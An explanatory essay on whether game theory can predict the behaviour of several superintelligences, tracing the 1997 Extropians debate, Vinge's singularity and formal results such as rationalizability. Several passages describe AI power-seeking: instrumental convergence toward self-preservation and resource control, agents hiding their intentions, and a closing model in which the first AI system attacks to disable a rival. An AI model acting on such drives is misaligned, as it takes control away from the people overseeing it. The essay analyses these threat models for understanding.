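# Game theory among several superintelligences, and whether it makes the world after the singularity predictable

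## How did the dispute over game theory after the singularity begin?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists use it to analyse auctions and price wars, and biologists use it to analyse contests between animals. Since the 1990s a few writers have also applied it to machines far more intelligent than any human, hoping to predict something about the period after the singularity, which many others consider unpredictable.

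A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field that matters. The singularity is the point at which minds smarter than humans begin to drive events; some people who use the word add that nobody before that point can foresee what will follow it. One agency might hold power after the singularity, or several might. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gave the name "singleton" to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. In a multipolar outcome, several superintelligent agents hold power and none can overrule the rest. Game theory is most useful for multipolar outcomes, because each agent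 must consider what the others will do.

### A game for two superintelligences

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A player's payoffs come from a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the player wants more. These numbers reflect everything the player cares about, not just money or pleasure, so a generous player's payoffs already include what that player wants for others.

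The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, although both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately, but any situation with the same order of payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma. Let A and B be two superintelligences that share a region of space. Each must decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to respect the border between them (cooperate) or seize what lies across it (defect). In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

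| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets more by defecting in both cases, whatever A thinks of B's character. The same is true if A is unsure what B will do. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability *p*, A can expect 3*p* on average from cooperating and 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, from defecting. The difference is 1 + *p*, which is always positive. The same reasoning applies to B, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

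A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone to cooperating drops from 1 to 0. It is the only equilibrium in the game. Under mutual cooperation, either player can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting, and when only one player defects, the other can go from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Yet both players would get more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. This reasoning applies no matter how intelligent A and B are.

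### Vinge's opaque wall

The best-known case against any such forecast came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In January 1983, Vinge wrote in the magazine *Omni* that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". The SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry lists that column as the earliest printed use of the word in this sense. It also quotes Vinge's later account of a 1982 panel where the idea first took shape. Vinge reasoned that once the creative impetus no longer came from humans, the result would be "in some sense unknowable".

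Ten years later, Vinge (1993) set out the argument at length in *Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He illustrated its effect on forecasting with the experience of science-fiction writers like himself. They had once placed galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable within decades, and they "felt an opaque wall across the future".

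Vinge had reasons for the image, and one was speed. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, whereas humans can run what-ifs in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals. But Vinge thought speed was the less important reason. He called a human-level mind on a fast clock "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of doggy living. "Strong superhumanity" would differ in kind, and Vinge believed that the best guesses about the future had to start from there. He also expected such minds to exchange thoughts through channels far wider than speech. Pieces of a self might then be copied and merged, and self-awareness might grow or shrink to suit the problem.

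These reasons bear on game theory in different ways. The novelists' trouble is evidence that nobody can write a detailed story about the period, but it might still be possible to make general statements about it. Speed affects when things happen more than what happens. The merging of selves poses the most difficulty, because a game starts from a list of players, and it is unclear who belongs on the list if A and B can pool half their memories one day and split into five the next. Even so, Vinge expected certain human notions of ethics to apply, and wondered whether the bandwidth of a connection might mark where one self ends and another begins.

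### The exchange of August 1997

The dispute over game theory began as a debate about consent. Subscribers to the Extropians email list discussed life extension, mind uploading and other radical technologies. In August 1997, some of them were debating whether anyone could rightly freeze the newly dead for later revival, or copy a living person's mind into a computer, without permission. On August 11, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997) answered in *Freedom or death* that no human may override the will of another. Yudkowsky later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, but the views described here are those he held in 1997.

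He allowed one possible exception, for the "Powers", his word for superintelligent beings. He said that humans respect one another's motives because human history has taught them to guard against human nature, but that Powers that were never mistaken might invent different rules. He then added the sentence that started the dispute: "I'm just not sure that game theory applies to posthumans." He thought the theory rested on "rather tenuous assumptions about lack of knowledge and conflicting goals".

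Both assumptions might fail. If all Powers shared exactly the same goals, they could not conflict, even hypothetically. Even if their goals differed, two Powers might arrange to reason in provably identical ways and so be sure of reaching the same decision. Yudkowsky concluded that in either case "the Powers have no need for game theory!"

If the payoffs in the table are units of some good, and A and B both want the total to be as large as possible, the four cells are worth 6, 5, 5 and 2 to each of them. Cooperating is then better whatever the other does (6 rather than 5, or 5 rather than 2), so there is no dilemma. If A and B keep the original payoffs but reason identically, only the two matching cells are possible, and each gets 3 by cooperating but 1 by defecting. So Yudkowsky was right that a prisoner's dilemma need not trap such minds. But anyone who knew the new payoffs could have predicted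 cooperation by the ordinary method, and more easily than the outcome of the original game, because the players' interests no longer conflict.

Yudkowsky's other case set a Power against a human. The Power might work out the human's entire line of logic in advance and then defect, whatever the human was going to do. He added that it might equally cooperate, because real life contains no true prisoner's dilemmas and "defecting always has continuing repercussions". Here too, perfect foresight does not change the best move in the payoff table. Defecting is best whether the opponent cooperates or defects, so a player who foresees the opponent's choice would defect, just as an ignorant player would. The example is forceful because the human, whom Yudkowsky imagined telling the Powers "Bad posthumans! No biscuit!", has no way to reward or punish them.

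Two days later the claim came up in a different discussion. Geoff Smith, another subscriber, had asked whether the universe would only become more Darwinian after the singularity. Anders Sandberg (1997), in *Galaxy brain problem*, said that it might depend on the payoffs, that is, on whether Darwinian competition would be more efficient than other ways of developing, and whether those who stopped developing would end up as raw material. Smith remarked the same day that, as someone had pointed out in another thread, game theory does not apply to post-singularity entities. Sandberg answered "Huh?" and asked that person to explain. He wrote that many results would stay the same with ultra-intelligent players, since game theorists often assume players more rational than most humans are. Smith (1997), in the same thread, looked back through the list, found the source and wrote "So this is the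 man to talk to", adding that he did not know enough to lean either way.

Yudkowsky (1997) admitted this in the same thread that evening and reposted the passage. He added that in a matter like forced uploading, a Power might see humans as "wholly deterministic phenomena in a one-shot PD" (prisoner's dilemma).

Sandberg (1997) replied more fully in the same thread on August 14, and conceded that Powers might upset certain games by second-guessing each other indefinitely or by coming up with utterly different strategies. But Sandberg argued that in most simple games they would probably do better than less-than-rational humans and "make the system very predictable". Sandberg also granted that a player who can simulate the opponent quite well is in an interesting position, but argued that even Powers cannot know everything, and that game theory still applies when information is limited.

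Vinge had argued that superior intelligence makes the future unpredictable. Sandberg thought it could also make players more predictable in simple games, where much of people's unpredictability comes from misreading the rules, losing their tempers or miscalculating. This claim covers only simple games. An agent with "utterly different strategies" has options the analyst left out, so the equilibrium the analyst calculated may not apply to the game the agent is playing.

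The next day, in a few lines posted to the same thread, Robin Hanson (1997), an economist then at Caltech, went further and argued that game theory should become more relevant. Players would become more rational, he wrote, and should also get better at managing "firewalls" between their internal plans and the image they show to others. This exposed a gap in Yudkowsky's case. Yudkowsky had pictured minds that easily read a weaker mind or agree to reason alike. If minds get better at hiding their intentions as they get better at reading others', two Powers may know no more about each other's intentions than two poker players do.

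*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1997) outlined a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. On August 16 of that year, Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, agreed with Hanson in the list's *Galaxy Brain Problem* thread (Bostrom, 1997), but saw a sense in which the opposite might be true. Game theory itself might show that only one superintelligence would originate from Earth. That superintelligence would then play only against Nature, and game theory might not help explain what it did. Bostrom was "not at all certain" of this, and warned against believing something because it would be interesting if true.

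Unlike Yudkowsky, he questions whether there will be anyone to apply the theory to, rather than the theory itself. Even a singleton would leave some use for game theory. Bostrom (1998) explained the following year, in *Singleton and programming*, that a singleton could contain many independent minds. Those minds might still bargain and compete under a common authority.

Another subscriber had defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Two weeks after the exchange, Bostrom (1997) objected in *Black Goo* that, under this definition, the singularity would not occur for anyone who found a way to make a meaningful prediction, even in the midst of runaway change. He suggested calling the limit of foresight "the horizon" and using "singularity" for the runaway change itself.

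### The 1998 colloquium

A year later, Hanson tried to settle the wider question in a more orderly way with a written colloquium, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians list in September 1998.

Bostrom split Vinge's idea into separate claims about very fast progress, superintelligence and unpredictability, and doubted the last. He pointed out that unpredictability is a strong claim because it means that nothing can be known about the post-singularity world. Anyone who accepted it would have no reason to try to steer events, since no present action would have a foreseeable effect after the singularity. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes Bostrom's counterexamples. A superintelligence would probably start a wave of space colonisation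 that spread at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, "some aspects of their behaviour" should be predictable from considerations of economic rationality.

That second prediction summarizes the 1997 argument, but Bostrom limited it to some aspects of behaviour and made it depend on there being several agents, which he suspected there might not be. For much of the rest of his comment, he based his predictions on values instead of competition. Under what he called the track hypothesis, the world settles into whatever state best serves the values that its makers built in.

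Hanson attacked Vinge's comparison between humans and goldfish. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas humans can think abstractly and already know a good deal about minds in general. New kinds of mind might require new concepts, but Hanson saw little reason to think that nobody could explain those concepts to us. Vinge thought a wall blocked our view of the future, but Hanson thought the view "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". Much of the disagreement is over the words "as usual", because forecasters routinely deal with such uncertainty by giving more weight to some possibilities than to others.

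Michael Nielsen, a physicist working on quantum information, made that idea precise. On Nielsen's account, an event is predictable if we do not assign equal probabilities to all the possible futures. Before the 1996 American election, for example, people could think Clinton more likely to win than Dole without being certain of it. By that standard, one can learn something about the far future by ruling things out. If signals cannot travel faster than light, no machine will send one that does. Elementary quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states, which physicists noticed only in 1982, although the underlying facts had been known since the 1920s. Nielsen's example of a limit from computer science was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of a logic circuit from a short description of it, when the circuit itself may be enormously larger. The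 problem is solvable in principle, but the computing time grows so fast that even modest cases are out of practical reach.

Such limits support Sandberg's remark in the 1997 exchange that even Powers cannot know everything. If two agents are a light-hour apart, neither can know what the other has done in the past hour, however clever it is. Some calculations about an opponent's behaviour will also require more computation than any agent can perform.

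Yudkowsky's contribution was by far the most radical in the collection. He wrote that what people take for granted about the world ultimately comes from evolution, the macroscopic laws of physics or "mortal game theory", and that none of these would survive the singularity. He made his case about game theory through questions. Regardless of whether super-agents could predict each other's actions, would they have conflicting goals? Would resources be limited? Would there be "more than one abstractable agent"?

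The opening clause is a change from the year before, when mutual prediction had been half of his case. The three questions are a fair list of what any strategic forecast has to assume, whether or not one shares his confidence that mortal game theory would perish. Without conflicting goals, the table becomes the harmless version with 6, 5, 5 and 2. Without scarcity, there is nothing across the border worth taking, so the 5 for seizing it falls to 3 or less. If A and B are one agent, there is no game. Bostrom's and Nielsen's comments suggest an answer on scarcity. A colonisation wave that travels slower than light will have reached only a finite volume by any given date, so agents who want as much matter as possible will always find it scarce. Physics does not answer the questions about goals and separate agents in this way.

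In his replies, Vinge partly retreated. He restated his position as two claims, that superhuman intelligence looked plausible within a few years of further progress and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and that over the past five or ten years he had come to find a more level-headed view more plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human being, with everything beneath it supplying an extraordinarily good "intuition". Intuitively, he still favoured the strong claim. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though he did not know why Vinge still liked the word.

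Vinge attached to his replies a short essay from 1996 that takes the difficulty about players further than anything in the debate. It describes a network of billions of nodes, many with superhuman power, whose identities keep changing as the links between them widen and narrow. Vinge's model was bacteria, which trade genes across a wide range of types, so that losers as well as winners contribute to later solutions. Competition there would be "more a sharing in which the losers continue to participate". If so, A and B in the table are the wrong units, and nobody in 1998 proposed a way to identify the right ones.

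### Moves, patterns and institutions

Some of the disagreement arose because "predict" can refer to tasks of very different difficulty. It can mean forecasting each move an agent will make, or describing the general pattern of its behaviour, such as whether it will trade, threaten or keep its bargains. Most ambitiously, it can mean foreseeing the institutions of a whole society, including who owns what, who enforces agreements and what happens to those with little power.

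Vinge's side has the better case on single moves. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even when we know its final goals. He argues by contradiction that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be equally smart, which the definition of superintelligence rules out. The argument is persuasive for a long run of decisions in a complex setting, but it goes too far as a universal claim. Anyone of ordinary intelligence who knows the payoffs in the table can predict that A will defect. A move is hard to predict when the agent has many options and we cannot rank them.

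Patterns are easier to predict, sometimes much easier. As Yampolskiy notes, the developers of the chess machine Deep Blue and the game-playing program AlphaZero did not know what their systems would decide at each turn, but they could predict that the systems would try to win, and they won. Those programs faced weaker opponents, however, which made the outcome easier to predict. If two equally strong programs played each other, knowing that both would try to win would not be enough to predict the winner. Similarly, the goals of several superintelligences in conflict do not determine the result on their own, so a forecaster also needs an account of how those goals interact. Bostrom's remark about economic rationality and Sandberg's about simple games are both claims about patterns.

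Even the optimists of 1998 were cautious about institutions. Nielsen was confident about physical limits but "not sure" that anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would evolve, given how poorly such forecasts do for present-day society. But patterns of behavior depend on institutions. Suppose that A and B have set up an arbiter that takes 3 units from anyone who defects. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 2, less than the 3 from cooperating, and defecting against a defector yields −2, less than the 0 from cooperating. Both players therefore cooperate, whereas the same players, with the same intelligence, would both defect without the arbiter. The original table doesn't determine whether A and B would create one.

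## Why might game theory describe minds that we cannot understand?

The payoff table for A and B left out how either of them thinks. Its numbers could be the same for oil companies as for machines whose reasoning no human could follow. If a player is uncertain, the analyst must add what that player believes, but doesn't need to include how it came to believe it. So people may be able to solve a game even if its players' minds are as opaque as Vinge feared.

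Game theory also assumes very little about what a player wants. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences meet a few conditions acts as if it were maximising the average value of a utility function. The agent must be able to rank any two prospects, its rankings must not run in a circle, and it must meet two further conditions on how it treats probabilities. The economist Wim Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that economics and AI research share this idealised agent. He quotes two computer scientists who describe the aim of their field as "a synthetic homo economicus", the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks. People differ from that ideal in many ways. If a superintelligence differs from it less, game theory may describe it better than it describes people.

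### Two games that better players would play differently

In the game "guess two-thirds of the average", each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Even if everyone names 100, the target is 66.7, so a higher number never does better than 66.7 and sometimes does worse. A rational player therefore rules out every number above 66.7. A player who knows that the others are rational expects them to do the same, which puts the target at 44.4 or below, and so also rules out every number above 44.4. Each further step multiplies the ceiling by two-thirds. The ceiling is below 1 after twelve steps, and only 0 is never ruled out. The argument depends on common knowledge of rationality, meaning that every player is rational, every player knows this, every player knows that every player knows it, and so on.

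People do not play this way. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had 67 people play in four groups for a prize of about $13. In the first round the average guess was 36.73. Nobody chose 0, 6% chose below 10, and 10% chose above 67, which could not be the best guess whatever the others did. Almost half the guesses were near 33 or 22, the numbers a player reaches by starting at 50 and taking two-thirds once or twice. Over four rounds the groups' median guesses fell from between 28 and 35 to between 3 and 10, but Nagel found no sign that most players were reasoning more deeply. They mainly adjusted their guesses in whichever direction would have helped them the round before.

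A superintelligence that joined one of these groups would have been wrong to choose 0. Two-thirds of 36.73 is about 24.5, so a player who understood people well would have chosen a number close to that. Zero is the right choice only for a player who expects the others to follow the reasoning to 0 too. The game therefore supports Sandberg's 1997 claim that cleverer players can make a simple game more predictable, but only when the players know one another to be clever.

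As players of matching pennies improve, a forecaster gets worse at predicting the next coin but better at predicting the share of heads over a thousand rounds. In this game, A and B each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. A wins 1 from B if the coins match, and B wins 1 from A if they differ. If B shows heads with probability *q*, A can expect *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 from showing heads and 1 − 2*q* from showing tails. A therefore profits by always showing heads if *q* is above one half, and by always showing tails if it is below. B gives A nothing to exploit only when *q* is exactly one half, and the same holds for A. Human players fall into habits that an observant opponent can use. As they improve, they lose these habits and come closer to showing heads at random half the time.

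The predicted share can be less obvious. Suppose a match on heads now pays A 3 instead of 1, at B's expense. A can expect 4*q* − 1 from heads and 1 − 2*q* from tails, and these are equal when *q*, B's share of heads, is one third. The same calculation for B's payoffs shows that A's share is also one third, even though a match on heads pays A the most. The coins should match on heads in one round out of nine, and A should win a third of a unit per round on average.

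This forecast is unusually robust because a player who mixes in these proportions gets at least the predicted average whatever the opponent does, so neither player has to guess what the other believes. A's intelligence would not necessarily help it predict B's random choice, because B could tie that choice to a chaotic physical process, in which tiny uncertainties grow quickly. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that chaos makes some exact forecasts impossible for any intelligence, although the statistics of the motion may still be predictable.

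### Predicting the result without the moves

Deep Blue's developers knew what it would aim for but not which moves it would play. Yudkowsky, whose doubts had started the 1997 dispute, later explained how that can be enough to predict a result. In *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he imagines watching the chess champion Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart and would guess the same next move for either man, yet he is confident that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor riding to the airport in a friend's car can predict where the car will stop without being able to predict each turn, as long as the visitor knows where the friend wants to go and that the friend drives and plans well enough to get there.

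*Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to distinguish predicting a player's moves from predicting who will win. Before each turn, an onlooker assigns a probability to each legal move Deep Blue could make. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those same probabilities. The onlooker's forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but the onlooker expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A strange move by Deep Blue probably has an advantage that the onlooker missed, whereas a strange move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

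A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* found this unremarkable. If someone sets a thermostat to 20°C, anyone can predict the room's temperature for months ahead, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather. The comparison is a good one, but the method fails when two equally powerful thermostats in one room have different settings, because neither setting reliably predicts the temperature. Several superintelligences pose the same problem, as do two equally strong chess programs. A game theorist has to know what their goals are before working out how those goals interact.

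### Goals that serve most other goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives three ways to find out what a superintelligence wants. If its designers were competent, it will want what they meant it to want. If it began as a detailed copy of a human brain, it may have inherited human motives. Even if we know nothing about its final goal, we may be able to work out what it would need to achieve that goal.

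That last route rests on Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. A machine that wants to calculate the digits of pi and one that wants to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay will each get further if it continues to exist, keeps its present goal, reasons better, improves its technology, and controls more matter and energy. Even a machine that cared only about its home planet would have a reason to gather resources elsewhere, because it could use them to compute better plans for the planet or build stronger defences around it. Bostrom adds that such predictions become more useful as an agent becomes more intelligent, since it is then more likely to notice what would help it.

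The thesis lets a game theorist fill in part of the payoff table. Someone who knows nothing about A's final goal can still assume that A prefers more territory to less. The thesis also suggests an answer to Yudkowsky's question of whether superintelligences would have conflicting goals. A machine that calculates pi and a machine that counts sand have compatible final goals, but they could still compete for matter that both can use.

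Bostrom's argument is strongest for a singleton, however, where game theory applies least. An agent that starts late has no reason to send out probes if its rivals have already claimed every reachable star. Bostrom says that other powerful agents complicate these instrumental reasons "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". He also warns that the thesis does not make specific actions predictable, because a superintelligence might pursue resources by a plan that would never occur to us, perhaps using undiscovered physics.

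The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made a similar argument about states. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz (1988) argued that explaining war requires looking at how the structure of the international system affects what states do, and that the inborn lust for power many earlier writers had blamed is not enough to cause war on its own. No authority stands above the states, so any state that wants to survive must defend itself. Democracies and dictatorships in the same position will therefore act alike in some respects. According to a summary of Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* on adambrown.info, he predicts that states prefer to join the weaker of two coalitions, "because power is a means not an end".

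These premises carry over easily to superintelligences. By definition, no agent in a multipolar outcome can overrule the rest, and Bostrom argues that nearly every agent has a reason to survive. If structure explained the behaviour of states well, that would be evidence that we can forecast agents' dealings without understanding the agents.

But structure explains that behaviour only loosely. Waltz noted that many historians blame the First World War on two closely balanced coalitions and the Second on the failure to form a coalition that would have restored the balance. According to the adambrown.info summary, he conceded that his theory's predictions are indeterminate, because it implies only a loose condition of balance. Lecture notes on Waltz from MIT OpenCourseWare say that some critics think his premises constrain states less than he thought, while others accept that the premises are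 constraining but argue that they belong to a particular historical period and could change. Both groups conclude that more outcomes are possible than the theory allows. If superintelligences set up an arbiter over themselves, like the one that took 3 units from every defector, they would be changing the premises.

### What rationality leaves open

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player's own rationality is enough to determine what it will do, and in the guessing game common knowledge of rationality is enough. David Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, and Douglas Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, independently asked how much such reasoning can determine in games generally. Both called their answer rationalizability. A strategy is rationalizable if a consistent chain of beliefs supports it: it is the best reply to something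 the opponent might do, which is itself the best reply to something the player might do, and so on without end.

Bernheim illustrated the idea with a game in which each player has four options. No chain of beliefs supports the fourth option for either player. Removing both fourth options leaves this game, with A's payoff listed first.

| | B plays left | B plays centre | B plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
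| **A plays top** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| **A plays middle** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| **A plays bottom** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for A to play middle and B to play centre, where each gets 3 and would get 2 by switching alone. But A can also justify playing top, which is best if B plays right. B would play right if B expected bottom, A would play bottom if A expected left, and B would play left if B expected top, which completes the loop. This loop justifies top and bottom for A and left and right for B. The equilibrium options are also rationalizable, so two perfectly rational players, each certain that the other is rational, could end up in any of the nine cells.

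More intelligence would not shorten the list, because none of these chains of reasoning contains a mistake. The players also may not want the equilibrium. If both keep to the corners and each is equally likely to outguess the other, they average 3.5 each, more than the 3 they each get at the equilibrium. Bernheim writes that the question of whether a player should expect an opponent to make the conventional choice "is one of psychology, not rationality". This is a serious problem for the argument from abstraction, whose appeal was that it didn't need psychology.

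Bernheim allows that equilibrium is sometimes a natural prediction, as when players can talk beforehand but nobody can enforce what they agree. A Nash equilibrium is then the only kind of agreement that no player has a reason to break if the others keep it. Superintelligences would presumably be able to talk. Player A might still break such an agreement because it expects player B to break it, and thinks B will do so because B expects the same of A. Bernheim calls this possible but improbable.

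### Correct beliefs about one another

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995), the game theorists Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger worked out what players would have to know for their expectations about each other to form a Nash equilibrium. With two players, it is enough that each knows the other's payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other expects. To "know" something here means to assign it a probability of 1.

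Bernheim's game shows why. Suppose A expects B to play right. B knows this and knows that A is rational, so B expects A to play top. A knows that B expects top, so A must expect B to play left, which contradicts A's original expectation. The chains that supported the corner options depended on each player being wrong about what the other believed. Once each player knows what the other expects, only middle and centre remain.

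With three or more players, these conditions are no longer enough. Aumann and Brandenburger also require that the players' expectations be common knowledge and that the players share a common prior, which means that their probability estimates differ only because they have received different information. They give a three-player example in which everyone is rational, everyone knows what everyone else expects, and no two players disagree about a third, yet the expectations do not form an equilibrium.

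These conditions are demanding even for people, and Aumann and Brandenburger ask whether anyone can know what others think. They suggest that a woman buying a car might know what the salesman thinks if she knows the statistics he has about how customers bargain. But such statistics come from long experience with many similar buyers, and none would exist for a handful of superintelligences, each built differently and meeting for the first time. Machines from rival developers might not start from a common prior either. A survey, *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory*, ends by expressing "dissatisfaction" with such justifications of Nash equilibrium, partly because of doubts about common priors.

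The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so players can also reach an equilibrium by luck, or by habit after many rounds, as Nagel's subjects were beginning to do. Superintelligences might be much better than people at working out what others expect, but Hanson pointed out in 1997 that they might also be much better at hiding what they themselves expect. Having more players may also make expectations harder to work out. Waltz (2000) argued that competition between states is more complicated among many powers than between two, because uncertainties about who can do what multiply as the number of powers grows.

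### Payoffs and options that the modeller has to guess

So far the analyst has had a finished table, but in practice somebody has to fill it in, and a small error can change the forecast. In the original border game, seizing a peaceful neighbour's territory was worth 5. Suppose that seizure destroys much of what it captures, so that it is worth only 2, and every other number stays the same. If A thinks B will respect the border with probability *p*, A can now expect 3*p* from respecting it and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from seizing. Respecting the border is better whenever *p* is above one half. Mutual respect and mutual seizure are now both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the players expect of each other.

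We cannot tell from Bostrom's thesis which game A and B are in, because both versions of A want more territory. They differ in how much of A survives an attack, which depends on weapons nobody has invented yet.

The list of options is even harder to specify. Suppose that A, but not B, can lay an ambush. The ambush is worth 2 to A whatever B does, and against it B gets 3 by staying at home but 0 by seizing. In the original game both players always seized. Now, if B always seizes, A prefers the ambush. If A always lays the ambush, B prefers to stay at home, and if B always stays at home, A goes back to seizing. The game now resembles matching pennies. In its only equilibrium, A seizes three times in four and otherwise lays the ambush, while B seizes three times in four and otherwise stays at home. Both seize in nine cases out of sixteen, so an analyst who had not thought of the ambush, and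 so predicted mutual seizure every time, would be wrong almost half the time even though both players were perfectly rational.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent uncontainable in a domain if we cannot hold all of its possible strategies in our minds. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but not in the wider world, because the novice knows it will not act outside the game. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes a stronger form, in which we do not know all the rules and might not recognise the agent's solution even if someone showed it to us. For example, an eleventh-century reader might not recognise the blueprint of a modern air conditioner as a way to cool a room.

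The simple games that best support prediction are therefore a special case. *Vingean uncertainty* makes an exception to its thesis for extremely simple, closed domains, where people may already know the best possible play. Matching pennies is such a domain as long as the players can only turn coins. If A can bribe whoever carries B's coin, or bounce a laser off it, the mathematics of heads and tails no longer describes the contest. How common closed games will be in the real world depends on whether the agents have reasons to close them, for instance by fixing rules that each can check the others are obeying.

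### Would a superintelligence have a stable utility function?

The remaining assumption is that each player has fixed, consistent preferences. The usual argument for consistency is that a trader can take money from an agent with inconsistent preferences. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and will pay a little to swap any item for one it prefers. If it starts with Y, it will pay to swap Y for X, then X for Z, then Z for Y. It ends up with Y again, minus three payments. Similar tricks with bets work on agents whose beliefs break the rules of probability. One might expect a superintelligence to notice such flaws and remove them.

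Bostrom doubts that an agent would always correct inconsistent probabilities. He argues that it loses little by keeping them if it never expects to meet a clever bookmaker or simply refuses to bet, and it saves the effort of correcting itself. This argument is weaker when several superintelligences exist, because each could act as a clever bookmaker to the others. Rivalry gives an agent a reason to remove flaws, but only those its rivals could exploit.

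An agent normally has a reason to keep its present goals, since a future self with different goals would stop pursuing them. But Bostrom lists exceptions, two of which arise from the presence of other agents. An agent may have a reason to change its goals to please or frustrate others who care what those goals are. It may also gain by adopting new goals if it can show them to others. If A rewrites itself so that breaking a promise lowers its payoff by 3 units, and B can verify the change, B has a reason to make a deal with A that it would otherwise have refused. A has then chosen its own payoffs during the game, so the analyst has to start from the goals A had before the change. Advanced programs might also swap memories and skills so freely that, as Bostrom puts it, they would be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. He suggests that it might then be better to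 count agents by their final goals than by their bodies or memories, which gives game theorists a way to list the players.

Naudé doubts the whole framework. An agent that maximises expected utility needs a list of the possible states of the world and their probabilities. Leonard Savage, the statistician who generalised the theory in 1954, thought it suited only "small worlds" where such a list is possible. Naudé infers that AI systems built this way will be narrow, and so pose little threat of a singularity. That inference is doubtful, because the machine may not be confined to a small world even if the analyst's description of it is. But if A discovers possibilities that were on nobody's list, including its own, we cannot use the theory to work out how A will rank them.

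Utility functions can also be too flexible. If an analyst can define A's preferences over entire histories of the world, some utility function will fit anything A does, because it can assign the highest number to whatever happened. Such a function is consistent, but it can't be used to predict what A will do next. To make a forecast, the analyst has to specify A's preferences in advance, in terms simple enough to apply to situations that have not yet arisen.

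## Would there be several superintelligences, and would they stay separate?

The border game needs both A and B. Bostrom suspected in 1997 that only one superintelligence would originate from Earth. One agent might get far enough ahead to overrule all the others, or agents of similar strength might merge, and either would result in a singleton.

### A race between attack and defence

*The Polarity Problem*, a paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, treats the first route as a race between A, the first AI system able to plan strategically and seek power, and B, the second. A would do better if nobody could interfere with its plans, so it prepares an attack that would permanently disable B. B expects this and prepares a defence. If A finishes its attack first, A becomes the only such system, but if B finishes its defence first, both survive.

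The result depends on how long three things take. The lag time is how far B's development trails A's, the attack time is how long A needs to plan and carry out its attack, and the defence time is how long B needs to protect itself. Each system also goes through a takeoff, during which it becomes able to attack or defend at all. A can therefore strike after the takeoff time plus the attack time, and B is safe after the lag time plus the takeoff time plus the defence time. The model assumes that takeoff takes equally long for both, so it cancels out, and A ends up alone if

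attack time < lag time + defence time.

A single survivor is more likely if the lag is longer or defences take longer to prepare, and less likely if attacks take longer to prepare. Suppose that an attack takes 10 days to prepare and a defence takes 7, and that B is 5 days behind A. Although the defence takes less time, B's won't be ready until day 12 and A can attack on day 10, so A wins.

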